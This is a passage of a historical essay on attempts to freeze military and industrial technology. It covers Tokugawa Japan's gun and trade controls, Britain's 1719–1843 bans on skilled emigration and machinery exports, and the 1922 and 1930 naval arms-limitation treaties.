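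The shogunate also limited the building of ocean-going ships. In the 1630s it forbade Japanese people to go abroad, expelled the Portuguese and confined Dutch and Chinese traders to Nagasaki. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) attributes this closure to fear of Japanese Christians and their Portuguese supporters. The closure also stopped the western lords from buying arms overseas or growing rich on foreign trade. As under the early Ming, the ruler profited from the remaining trade. The shogun's treasury bought the Dutch cargoes and resold them to Japanese merchants for a little over twice what it had paid.

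Together these rules made it very hard to prepare for war. A lord who wanted to rebel needed guns, money and allies, and had to get them without putting his family in danger. Inside Japan, the shogunate came close to Assadi's first condition, a government strong enough to stop competition among everyone below it. But the lords still had armies, so the shogunate had no monopoly on force and depended on keeping any one lord from gaining an advantage.

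### Perrin's thesis and its appeal

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun: Japan's Reversion to the Sword, 1543–1879*. The historian Watt (1979) summarises his argument in *A Giant Step Back*, a review for Dartmouth's alumni magazine. Perrin thought that by the late sixteenth century Japan had probably surpassed every European country in the number and quality of its guns and in skill at using them. In his account, Japan began to give them up from 1603, mainly because the samurai, hereditary warriors who had spent their lives mastering the sword, hated being shot by peasants with a little training. The government monopolised gunmaking and allowed only a tiny output until guns fell out of use.

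Perrin argued against the idea that people will inevitably use any technology once someone invents it. If Japan had mastered the most effective weapon of its day, put it aside and still prospered, then nuclear weapons might not be inevitable either. RAIN's *Giving Up the Bomb* reviewed Perrin's book alongside one on the dangers of nuclear war, and recommended reading Perrin first. Some writers on AI now cite the Japanese case too.

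Watt enjoyed Perrin's story but doubted that its lesson applied elsewhere, because Japan was a closed feudal society in the middle of a long peace. He accepted Perrin's facts, but historians of Japan have since rejected them. Enomoto shows that the story is still common in English-language writing on gun control. Supporters of control cite it as a success, while an American gun-rights advocate cites it as proof that disarming a population takes a dictatorship.

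### How many guns there were

The surviving counts come from particular places and years, but they suggest that Japan had not given up guns. In 1634 the lord of Kumamoto, in the southwest, found that villagers in some major parts of his domain had 1,630 guns. In 1641 he found 2,173. He had also ordered ordinary villagers to carry short swords, and fined those who didn't. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had grown to 586 by 1836.

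Warriors were not the only people who still had guns. In Matsumoto, in central Japan, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200. Enomoto takes this as a sign that villagers generally owned more guns than warriors did, but one domain is not enough to show that, and another of Enomoto's examples compares village guns in 1863 with a quota for a lord's armoury in 1633.

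A common estimate is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation nationwide. That would be one gun for every 150 to 200 people, using Japan's 1850s population of about 30 million. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, notes that the estimate is based on the size of the warrior class, so the true number could be far higher.

Villagers mostly used these guns to protect crops from boar and deer. Howell argues that for much of the period people thought of them as farm tools, like hoes. From the mid-seventeenth century, officials licensed guns for hunting and guns only for scaring animals off, which farmers were supposed to fire without a bullet. They rarely allowed a gun for self-defence. The 1687 count in Matsumoto covered 1,040 village guns, of which 439 were for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence.

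The officials in Matsumoto confiscated the other 500, so the licensing rules had some force. The shogun Tsunayoshi had ordered a national survey of guns that year. In *加賀藩領における鉄砲改めと狩猟・鳥獣害*, Andō (安藤, 2023) credits the survey with giving many domains their first real knowledge of the guns in their villages. The government had hoped its own forces could deal with the wild animals, but they couldn't, so it had to let villagers keep some guns.

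Villages did much of the daily checking. One village refused to renew a man's permission to use a gun because the villagers thought him selfish, and they gave the gun to someone more trustworthy. Villagers sealed guns that were no longer in use and had to report repairs and replacements to the domain.

Villagers also rarely shot at people. In 1610 the shogunate decreed that if villagers used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water, it would destroy the whole village. Enomoto describes an informal bargain between villagers and their lords, in which protesters fired guns as signals but not at officials, and lords did not shoot protesters. The main exception was the rising of 1637–38 in Shimabara and Amakusa, in the southwest, where an estimated 14,000 villagers fought a government army of about 120,000. Most of the rebels and their families died. One lord confiscated 324 guns from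 the few survivors in his area, but the shogunate soon replaced him, and in 1639 the new lord gave the guns back.

### The fall in orders at Sakai and Kunitomo

Gunsmiths were going out of business even though guns were common. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, writes that the shogunate "all but squeezed Japanese gun manufacturing out of existence". Manufacturing did decline, but the figures need careful interpretation.

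The best figures on gun production come from Sakai, where the magistrate's office kept a register of orders from 1652 to 1694. Published figures give 3,883 guns for 1653 and 2,483 for 1657. For the years around 1700, some sources give about 500 a year and others fewer than 50. The historian Yabuta (藪田, 2023), in *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, went back to the register and found that orders had fallen below 500, so 50 is probably a mistake. Sakai had 70 to 100 gunsmith households, so 500 orders would have meant five to seven a year for each, already a severe slump, and 50 would have meant less than one. The register counts orders, not finished guns. It also mixes new guns with repairs, so the output of new guns may have fallen further.

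A later list, covering sixteen of the years between 1708 and 1742, offers some support for this. It seems to include only bulk orders. Orders for new guns appear in just four of those years, and the rest are for repairs. The small domain of Takatori sent in 349 guns for repair over four years. Yabuta calls this the age of repair. Lords were maintaining inherited guns, many perhaps a century old, and buying very few new ones.

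The value of the shogunate's orders is better evidence of a decline at Kunitomo than the published gun totals. It fell from 501 gold *ryō* in 1672 to 300 and later 200, and some of the smiths turned to decorative metalwork and fireworks. People also cite the totals as evidence of a decline, but 387 guns for 1625 to 1673 and 284 for 1706 to 1714 work out to about 8 a year and then about 32, which would be a rise. The first total also looks too low, since Murase mentions an order for 100 guns in 1633 alone.

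Even good figures for these two places would exaggerate the national decline, because smiths elsewhere took over much of the village trade before the old centres were allowed to compete for it. Sakai's smiths were not allowed to make guns for farmers and hunters until 1746.

### What stopped improving

The Tokugawa controls were only loosely a freeze on possession, since people kept their guns, but they did much more to restrain military competition. To monitor the lords' purchases, the shogunate required Sakai's smiths from 1696 to report any order for a large gun immediately and orders for smaller ones once a month. In 1743 the shogunate's chief official at Osaka Castle heard that two smiths had an order for 800 new guns from the lord of Himeji. He had them questioned and learned that the lord only wanted 250 old guns repaired. After that, the smiths had to explain in writing any order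 for more than 50 guns. This verification system worked well enough to pick up a false rumour about one lord's order, and the lords presumably knew that it would detect a real order too.

Japanese guns hardly changed. Flintlocks, which strike a spark and need no burning cord, replaced matchlocks in European armies. The Japanese knew of flintlocks by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but in Japan they remained gifts and curiosities. Warriors spent money on decorating their matchlocks, and farmers handed theirs down with the licence until the guns wore out.

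In one case the shogunate banned an improvement. Kunitomo Ikkansai, a gunsmith from the village of Kunitomo, repaired a broken Dutch air gun around 1818 and then built his own version. The lord who had ordered it warned that the government might forbid the weapon if word spread. The government banned it in 1820, after Ikkansai had made about 14. He later built a reflecting telescope and used it to record sunspots. Japan evidently still had people who could improve guns, but they had little to gain by doing so.

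Privileged smiths also defended the old arrangements. In 1811 Ikkansai took an order for a large gun directly from the lord of Hikone. Kunitomo's elders accused him of breaking rules laid down by Ieyasu. The case went on for years before the shogunate ruled that the elders had relied on their privileges and let the village decline. It jailed two of them.

### Why the restraint lasted

Perrin's explanation, that warriors despised guns, is the weakest. Eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621. Ieyasu was famous for his marksmanship, lords displayed guns in their processions, and shoguns hunted with them. Warrior status did matter, mainly because it determined who could wear two swords in public and whose gun counted as a weapon.

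Peace explains more, because without battles armies lost few guns and could not learn that a rival's were better. Yet the last siege of the civil wars ended in 1615 and the Shimabara rising in 1638, and gunsmiths in Sakai were still taking thousands of orders in the 1650s. Perhaps the lords were replacing worn-out guns, or buying in case the peace failed. Peace alone did not end demand, and states at peace have often kept arming against each other.

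Gun production fell most steeply around the early 1670s and around 1700, after the shogunate had tightened licensing near Edo and then across the country. This suggests the gun laws reduced demand. But the shogunate had to repeat its 1661 licensing order in 1675, and lords often carried out such orders mostly for show. The laws also restricted mainly villagers, who were not the people most likely to start a war.

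The attendance system probably mattered more than any gun law, because it made rebellion dangerous and expensive for the lords. This also makes it hard to separate decree from peace as explanations, because the controls helped keep the peace, which in turn made them easier to bear. Every domain was under the same shogunate, so there is no uncontrolled part of Japan to compare with the rest.

Isolation allowed this to continue for so long. No foreign power attacked Japan in strength between the 1630s and the nineteenth century, so the Japanese could keep the same guns for two hundred years without losing a war. The closure rules were only part of the reason, because they kept Japanese lords away from foreign arms dealers but could not have stopped a foreign fleet.

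### Rearmament before and after Perry

Restraint on buying guns was weakening well before foreign warships put pressure on Japan. The ledgers of the Inoue, a family of Sakai gunsmiths, start in 1752 and list about 30 orders for new guns a year at first and more than 200 by the early 1840s. Hayashi (林, 2024), in *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*, notes that the Inoue were growing while Sakai's five old gunsmith houses declined. Yabuta attributes the wider recovery to a government campaign to encourage martial training, begun around 1790, and to worry about Russian ships in the north. Lords also began to order heavier guns. In 1861–63 Sakai as a whole was taking more than 1,500 orders, still mostly for matchlocks, and Yabuta describes Japan as having entered a new period of military expansion.

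As the number of landless people and outlaws in the countryside grew, villagers wanted guns for protection, and many got them without a licence. From 1805 officials issued a series of orders against these hidden guns, but in the late 1830s they offered to register them without punishing the owners. The village of Sanbagawa, northwest of Edo, counted 94 guns in 1839 and found six more on a recount. According to Howell, people came to see these guns as weapons again in the 1840s. In 1864 Sanbagawa promised to send two hunters and twelve other gun owners when the authorities called for armed men.

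Some Japanese officials also saw that matchlocks were out of date. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki administrator, imported Dutch guns and gave a public demonstration of Western drill and gunnery in 1841. Others denounced him for taking up foreign ideas. The British were then winning the First Opium War in China, which showed that a modern fleet could defeat an Asian empire.

In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open up. The shogunate could not fight him. Under treaties signed in 1858, it let foreign merchants trade in several ports from July 1859 and gave up the right to set tariffs above 5%. Western ships shelled Shimonoseki in 1864, which helped end the remaining resistance to open trade.

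Perry was an outside competitor, and the shogunate now faced a choice that the old system had been designed to avoid. Japan could not defend itself if the lords stayed weak, but they could overthrow the government if they rearmed. The shogunate could not afford to build up the country's defences alone, so it let the domains arm themselves. Orders for Japanese guns collapsed from 1865 as Western rifles replaced them. Satsuma and Chōshū, two western domains whose lords had been on the losing side in 1600, helped lead the overthrow of the shogunate in 1867–68, less than fifteen years after Perry's arrival.

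The old gunmaking centres could not keep up. Murase found that hardly anyone at Kunitomo studied Western guns after Perry came. Some smiths eventually tried to copy them but ran into problems with price and production. After two centuries of small, regulated orders, the village could not repeat what the smiths' predecessors had done in the 1540s, when they learned to make a foreign gun within a few years.

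Japan's present gun laws do not come from the Tokugawa controls. The Meiji government restricted military guns in 1872 but let people keep hunting guns. Enomoto traces the strict modern rules to the American-led occupation after 1945, which set out to disarm a defeated population. By March 1946 the occupation had collected almost 900,000 swords and more than 380,000 hunting guns.

### What the closure cost

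Japan opened to trade so suddenly that economists can roughly estimate what its closure had cost. Bernhofen and Brown asked how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53, the last years before Perry's treaties, to afford what it could have consumed with trade.

They compare the goods Japan imported once it opened with the goods it exported, and value both at the prices people paid while the country was closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Japan ships out silk that was worth 10 coins at home under the closure, and gets back cloth that would have cost 12. The gain is 2. For the whole economy,

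$$\Delta W = p^a c^f - p^a c^a = p^a T - p^a (x^a - x^f) \le p^a T$$

Here $p^a$ is the list of prices in the closed economy, $c$ is consumption, and $x$ is production. The superscript $a$ marks the closed economy and $f$ the trading one. $T$ is net imports, or $c^f - x^f$. A closed country consumes exactly what it produces, so $c^a = x^a$. Competitive producers choose the output worth most at the prices they face, so at prices $p^a$, $x^a$ is worth at least as much as $x^f$. The subtracted term therefore can't be negative, and the gain is at most $p^a T$.

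Bernhofen and Brown could not observe what Japan would have traded in 1851–53, so they used its actual trade in 1868–75, reduced slightly to allow for economic growth in between. This is reasonable if little else had changed, and they argue that Japan imported almost no modern machinery until later. They estimated a gain of about 0.22 gold ryō per person per year. Estimates of income per person in 1851–53 range from about 2.4 to 4.1 ryō, so the gain is between 5% and 9% of GDP. Bernhofen and Brown put the upper limit at 8 or 9%, and later summarised the result as about 7%.

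Two kinds of goods, woollen cloth and muskets, account for about two-thirds of the gain. Japan had no sheep, and its gunmaking had stagnated. The closed-economy prices for these goods come from a handful of Dutch and Chinese cargoes that sold as rarities, so the evidence is weakest for the largest part of the estimate. The opening itself also created some of the demand for muskets, since lords who had managed with old matchlocks suddenly needed modern guns.

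An earlier study estimated the gain from opening at as much as 65%. Bernhofen and Brown reply that it relied on the wages of urban workers and included years when Western technology was already arriving. Their figure covers only the 1850s and excludes the effect of technology on income, which they think was probably much larger. Industrialisation cut the real price of cotton cloth by three-quarters between the 1780s and 1840, so Japan probably lost less by staying closed in 1700 than in 1850.

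### Who gained

The Tokugawa gained the most, since the system kept their family in power for more than 250 years. The lords gave up their independence and much of their income, but most could expect to pass their domains to their heirs, which had been far from certain during the civil wars. Samurai kept their rank and stipends even though there was almost no fighting. The Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade, and could charge several times the Canton price for some cloth.

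Ordinary people did not choose the system, and it was very cruel to Christians and rebels. But it followed more than a century of civil war, and under it most people could leave their defence to the domain. A loss of 8% of income, if it was that high, seems fairly small in exchange for two centuries without war. The loss may have been unnecessary, though, because the attendance system might have kept the lords in check even with more foreign trade.

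The exposure to foreign force is harder to weigh. Japan had to accept unequal treaties and fought a civil war over who would lead the response, and it could have suffered much worse. It stayed independent partly because it rearmed quickly, and perhaps partly because of luck. The generations who enjoyed the peace had died long before Perry came, and they left the risk to people who had no say in it.

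## Freezes among industrial rivals: Britain's machinery export ban and the interwar naval treaties

Unlike Tokugawa Japan, eighteenth-century Britain had a strong rival nearby in France. It tried to protect its manufacturing lead with domestic laws, which could punish people who sold its methods but not the foreigners who bought them. After the First World War, when Britain, the United States and Japan could each build warships fast enough to alarm the other two, they tried a treaty that bound all three.

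### The laws on artisans and machines

In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad. The main worry at the time, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic, was the loss of iron founders and watchmakers. Few books explained how to do such work, so the surest way to steal a process was to bribe someone who knew it.

Notices in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, list the penalties. Under the 1719 act, a recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. An act of 1750 raised this to £500 and a year in prison for each worker, and to £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence. Workers abroad who did not return within six months of a warning from a British diplomat forfeited their property in Britain, could no longer inherit there, and became aliens in law.

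The 1750 act also banned the export of tools for making woollen and silk cloth. An exporter forfeited the tools and faced a £200 fine. A captain who knowingly carried them faced a £100 fine, and a customs officer who let them through faced the same fine and lost his job. An officer who seized tools kept half of what they sold for. Four acts between 1774 and 1786 extended the ban to machines for the cotton, iron and steel trades, and to models and plans of them. The government was still printing these rules in The Gazette in 1817.

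By then cotton was the most important trade. Richard Arkwright had patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and British mills using it could undersell hand spinners almost anywhere.

### How Samuel Slater took cotton spinning to Rhode Island

Samuel Slater learned the trade in a Derbyshire mill owned by Arkwright's partner Jedediah Strutt. He left in 1789, aged 21. Lehigh University's *Samuel Slater* reports that American bounties for skilled cotton workers attracted him, and the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater* reports that he disguised himself as a farmer. He took no drawings because he had memorised the machines.

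The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown had repeatedly tried and failed to spin cotton by water power. In letters quoted in Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*, Slater wrote to Brown in December 1789 and mentioned his experience of Arkwright's works, and Brown offered him all the profits if he could make the machines run. With help from local craftsmen, Slater produced his first yarn on 20 December 1790. One unskilled worker could spin 96 threads at once on the new frames. Rhode Island had 167 textile mills by 1815.

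The law did little to restrain Slater at any stage. Customs officers could search his trunk for plans, but he had memorized the designs. The heaviest penalties were for recruiters, but the people offering him money were in America, outside British jurisdiction. Once he had settled there, he had little reason to fear losing his rights in Britain.

American Heritage's *Father of Our Factory System* nevertheless judges the British measures so effective that, without Slater, America might have stayed purely agricultural for years. Brown's failures do suggest that the knowledge was hard to get, and Americans took two decades to build a working copy of Arkwright's system. But they also fought a war of independence in those decades, and the same article notes that cheap British cloth left them little incentive to make their own. The historian David Jeremy's *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology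 in the Global Cotton Industry* finds that cotton technology spread between Britain, France and the United States mainly through migrant artisans, and that the greatest barrier was the secretiveness of the people who had it. Mill owners would have guarded their methods even without the laws, so the laws can explain only part of the delay.

The delay was temporary. By the mid-nineteenth century the United States was the world's second-largest textile producer, and the economist Rosenbloom notes that its machine builders led the development of ring spinning, a newer method.

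### A ban with more and more holes

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) draws on the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement between 1780 and 1843. Jeremy concludes that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite officials' great ingenuity. He cites a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools around 1817. American customs officers asked Mearbeck whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England. He answered with a line from a satirical poem, that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it, and the officers laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy warns that few cases of such perjury are on record, though people who lied successfully had no reason to record it.

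Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* is a blog post that draws on Jeremy's article and compares the British laws with current controls on chip technology. It attributes the smuggling to weak customs and diplomatic services. One exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

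Parliament repealed the laws restricting workers' emigration in 1824, after a committee heard evidence against them, but did not yet lift the ban on exporting machines. A foreign manufacturer who could not buy a British machine could now legally hire the people who built it. One MP complained in 1826 that foreigners were doing so every day (*Exportation of Machinery*, in Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates).

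The Board of Trade was already allowing some machines to be exported. Its president, William Huskisson, admitted in Hansard in February 1825 that he had let out hydraulic presses and other articles under a discretion that was "perhaps not strictly legal". That June, a parliamentary committee recommended that officials keep using this discretion until Parliament changed the law. Huskisson explained in Hansard the next year that his rule was to permit bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material and to refuse modern ones whose value lay in their design.

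Officials could not easily judge how ingenious a machine was, though aiming the ban at what was hardest to copy sounds sensible. Emerson Tennent, an MP for Belfast, said in Parliament in 1841 (Hansard) that they went by weight, and that in practice a machine could pass if the screw driving it was an inch and a half across.

They also allowed the export of anything classed as a tool. By the 1840s "tools" included planing machines 20 to 30 feet long and lathes that could finish an iron beam in hours instead of weeks. With these, a foreign workshop could make the prohibited machines itself. Tennent compared the policy to giving foreigners the tree and refusing to send them the fruit. The laws had targeted workers in 1719, when the skill was theirs, but much of that skill was now built into machine tools, which Britain exported without limit.

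### Machine makers against cloth makers

As long as firms built the machines they used, they could only gain from keeping them from foreigners. Once machine making became a separate trade, the ban took customers away from one group of British firms to protect another. In the 1830s, the mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban sacrificed the makers of machinery to those who used it.

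Manufacturers who used the machines had two reasons to support the export ban. In an 1825 petition recorded in Hansard, Nottingham manufacturers said they feared that foreigners with the same machines would beat them in the market, and that they would have to follow their machinery abroad. Manufacturers also expected foreign orders to raise the price of machines at home, which was a reasonable fear in 1825, when machine makers had eighteen months of orders waiting. By December 1826 trade had collapsed, and the machine makers of Manchester told Parliament that they were out of work and starving while the law kept them from foreign customers.

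The manufacturers pointed to Scotland, where cotton spinners had bought their first machines from Lancashire but soon learned to build their own and stopped buying. They expected France and Belgium to do the same if Britain sold to them. The machine makers could reply that France and Belgium were already learning to build their own machines, partly because Britain refused to sell to them.

Under the ban, an inventor could patent a new spinning machine in France but could not legally ship one there. To earn anything from the patent, he had to open a factory abroad or license a foreign firm. Either way, he had to teach foreigners to build the machine, so the ban was helping to create the workshops it was meant to hold back.

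The manufacturers gradually stopped resisting. The linen spinners accepted repeal in 1839–40 because they hoped France would then drop a planned duty on their yarn. Mark Philips, an MP for Manchester, had both manufacturers and machine makers among his constituents. He had long sided with the manufacturers, but in February 1841 he asked for a new inquiry on behalf of the machine makers.

### What it cost to smuggle a cotton mill

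The debate that followed Philips's request contains the best evidence on how much the ban still hindered foreigners. According to a pamphlet by the machine makers, smuggling added 40 to 50% to the cost of bulky machines, 10 to 25% for small ones, and about 25% for the whole equipment of a cotton mill. Tennent said continental buyers would pay a premium of 50 to 75%. The machine makers may have quoted low figures because they wanted to show that the ban was useless, and Tennent may have quoted a high one because he was arguing at that point that British machines were still worth a great deal to foreigners.

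Tennent said that a new flax mill at Ghent had cost about £8 a spindle, while better machinery cost £4 10s to £5 in Belfast. Adding a 25% smuggling premium to the Belfast price gives about £5 12s to £6 5s, clearly cheaper than building in Belgium. Adding 75% gives about £7 18s to £8 15s, roughly the Ghent cost. The comparison is loose, because the Ghent figure seems to include a building with room for more spindles. Still, it suggests that the ban acted mainly as an export tax of uncertain size, with the proceeds going to smugglers and insurers. It also protected Belgian machine makers from British competition, as a tariff would have.

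Some exporters hardly hid their smuggling. One shipped 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth, labelled as parts for chopping straw, and boasted about it. Another, when the Board of Trade refused him a licence, said that the machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway. Legal exports also grew, from an official value of about £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840.

A committee recommended repealing the ban in June 1841. The Spectator welcomed the report and mocked the "somnolent manufacturers of Nottingham" who still objected. Parliament repealed the ban in August 1843. Hansard records the Earl of Dalhousie, speaking for the government, calling the prohibition "literally impracticable". Exporters could ship a machine in pieces, none of which was illegal by itself, and one witness had claimed that he could export Edinburgh Castle that way. Belgium was also selling machinery to Britain's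 colonies. The Earl of Stanhope replied that if the ban stopped nothing, repeal could hardly bring machine makers the great new trade that the government promised. This was a fair point, though smugglers' fees can reduce trade without stopping it. Stanhope entered a written protest on behalf of the manufacturers, but the repeal passed.

The ban probably helped British cotton firms most in its early years, when few people understood the new machines. Nobody can say how much it helped, because wars with France disrupted trade and travel for most of the years from 1793 to 1815 and would have slowed the spread of machinery even without an export law.

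### The bargain at Washington

In 1921 the three largest navies were heading into a race that their governments did not want to pay for. The United States was building sixteen capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan had adopted a plan for a fleet of sixteen modern ones, and its navy was taking close to a third of the national budget. Britain was about to build bigger ships in response. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of past attempts to limit weapons, names the wish to avoid a costly race as a primary motive for the naval limits that followed.

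At a conference in Washington in February 1922, the three powers signed a treaty with France and Italy. They abandoned most of the ships they were building and agreed, with a few exceptions, to start no new capital ships for ten years. Later replacements could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches, and no country could replace a ship less than twenty years old. The treaty also set a total tonnage for each fleet, according to the official copy from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924). The table includes the separate totals for aircraft carriers.

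| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Equivalent in 35,000-ton ships | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The first three totals give the ratio 5:5:3. Japan's fleet would eventually shrink to nine ships of the largest size allowed, when its navy had planned on sixteen. In the meantime Japan kept ten existing ships, most of them well under the size limit. The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of the American total, or 367,500 tons, instead of 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size.

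One and a half ships mattered because Japanese planners believed, as a rule of thumb, that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be about 1.5 times as strong as theirs. If Japan had 70% of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong, which was just too little. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was enough. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that it had permission to settle for 60%, so the Americans waited for it to accept that figure.

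The United States agreed not to fortify Guam, which Weapons and Warfare describes as a concession made to win Japan's consent to the ratio. Without a strong base there, an American fleet would have to fight 3,000 miles from Pearl Harbor, its nearest main base.

The head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, thought the treaty was a good deal for Japan. Japan entered the talks with 55% of America's capital ships but only 18% of its GDP, according to the article *Washington Naval Treaty*. In an unlimited race, the Americans could outbuild Japan several times over. Katō saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. His chief naval aide, Katō Kanji (no relation), instead concluded from America's industrial power that war was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare as thoroughly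 as it could.

### Competition moves to other ships

The treaty defined a capital ship as one that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Cruisers had to stay within those limits, but a navy could build as many as it liked. All five signatories quickly made the maximum their standard, building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because a smaller ship might meet a rival's that was built to the limit. Negotiators at Geneva tried to limit the number of cruisers in 1927 but failed. Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer large ones that could cross the Pacific.

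The treaty also did not limit submarines. Britain, which had lost many ships to German submarines in the war, proposed abolishing them, but France refused.

The treaty's rules encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers. Most navies already had about as many battleships as the treaty allowed, but hardly any carriers. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty, each could also convert two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. In the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, aircraft from the two Japanese carriers helped sink battleships, the kind of ship the treaty had been written to control. Navies would surely have built carriers without the treaty, but probably not such large ones so soon.

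A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, was meant to close these gaps. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on every important type of warship. The United States could have 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan was allowed about 70% of the American tonnage in smaller cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Article 1 extended the break in battleship building to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). France and Italy could not agree on a ratio between their navies and stayed out of the new limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

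Navies then built the types of ships that remained unrestricted. Warships under 600 tons were exempt, so Japan built torpedo boats just below that size and put so many weapons on them that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934 and most of its crew drowned.

### Exemptions and cheating

The treaty contained exceptions and loopholes from the start. Japan had just finished the battleship *Mutsu* and refused to scrap it. To restore the balance, the United States kept two more ships it had under construction, and Britain won the right to build two new ones, HMS *Nelson* and HMS *Rodney*. The 1922 treaty also did not count carriers of less than 10,000 tons toward its limits. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to use this loophole, but the London treaty closed it before the ship was finished.

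The Americans stretched a different clause. The treaty limited converted carriers to 33,000 tons, but it also allowed a navy to add 3,000 tons to an existing ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, describes this provision as meant for rebuilding older ships. The United States applied it to the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which came out at about 36,000 tons.

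Other ships were heavier than their owners admitted. Japan's *Myōkō* cruisers exceeded 10,000 tons by roughly a tenth, and some Italian cruisers did too. Japan declared its later *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons, but the ships were far heavier. It also designed them so that their 6-inch guns could be replaced with 8-inch ones, and made the change after the treaties ended.

The naval treaties did not provide for inspection. Governments told each other the size and dates of their new ships, and naval attachés looked at what they could. This was adequate for the main rule, because nobody could hide a battleship on a slipway for three years, but observers could not determine a cruiser's weight by looking at it. Some navies therefore cheated by giving ships thicker armour or more guns, but none built a secret battle fleet while the treaties were in force.

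### Japan's notice of 1934

The treaty ended because Japan openly withdrew, following the treaty's procedure. Any party could leave at the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934.

The officers around Katō Kanji had never accepted the ratio. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi approved the London treaty over the naval staff's objections, they accused him of overriding the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died of his wounds the next year. In 1931 a former American codebreaker published a book revealing that his office had read Japan's telegrams in 1921, which made the ratio look like a swindle. That September the Japanese army invaded Manchuria, and in 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister. Over the next two years the navy forced out many of the senior officers who supported the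 treaties.

Japan then asked for equality with the other two, with one upper limit for all. The Americans and the British, who had interests in two oceans, refused. Japan left the last round of talks in January 1936. Britain began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could. That November, Japan began the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and had 18-inch guns.

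### Fifteen years of savings, or a bad preparation for war

The first argument for the treaties is that they reduced battleship building. Between the signing in 1922 and the end of 1936, Britain, the United States and Japan together began only two battleships, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*. Without the treaty, the programmes already approved in America and Japan would have produced some thirty capital ships, and Britain would have had to build more in response. Relations between the United States and Japan were also fairly good for most of the 1920s, and the British and Americans stopped treating each other as possible enemies at sea.

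Critics reply that the ratio humiliated Japan and gave its extremists a cause, while the long holiday weakened the countries that kept to the spirit of the agreement. Their argument is more convincing on the damage to industry. With almost no orders for heavy guns and armour, British firms closed plants and lost skilled workers, and when rearmament began, Britain had to buy armour plate from Czechoslovakia. But the treaties cannot explain why the American fleet was below its limits, because until 1934 Congress did not fund even the ships that the treaties allowed.

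The resentment was real, but it is hard to blame the treaties for Japan's turn to conquest. The army led that turn, and the Depression and the fighting in China contributed more to it than the limits on cruisers did. Even before the treaties set a ratio, Katō Kanji believed war was inevitable.

The disagreement depends largely on what the United States would have done after 1922 without a treaty. If Congress had finished the fleet it had started, Japan would have faced a much stronger opponent or spent itself into a crisis trying to keep up, and the treaty saved all sides a lot of money. If Congress had lost interest in battleships anyway, which is quite plausible given its record in the 1920s, the treaty saved the Americans less and mostly restrained Japan. Either way, the bargain looks better for the democracies than its critics allow. The losses came mainly in the treaty's last few years,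 when Britain and the United States continued to observe limits that Japan had already announced it would abandon.

### Why the shorter freeze restrained more

Britain's ban on exporting cotton machinery was law for 69 years, from 1774 to 1843, while the treaty ratio for capital ships lasted less than fifteen. But the naval limits held back ships that governments had already designed and started to pay for, whereas the British ban mostly raised prices for at least its last two decades.

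The export ban helped British cloth makers at the expense of machine makers and, until 1824, of workers who could have earned more abroad. The naval treaties helped taxpayers in all the signatory countries, and perhaps helped Japan's civilian governments most, since they could least afford a naval race. Shipyards and naval officers lost out. Britain's machine makers had to petition Parliament for years, whereas Japan's naval officers were armed and inside the government, and got their way by 1934.

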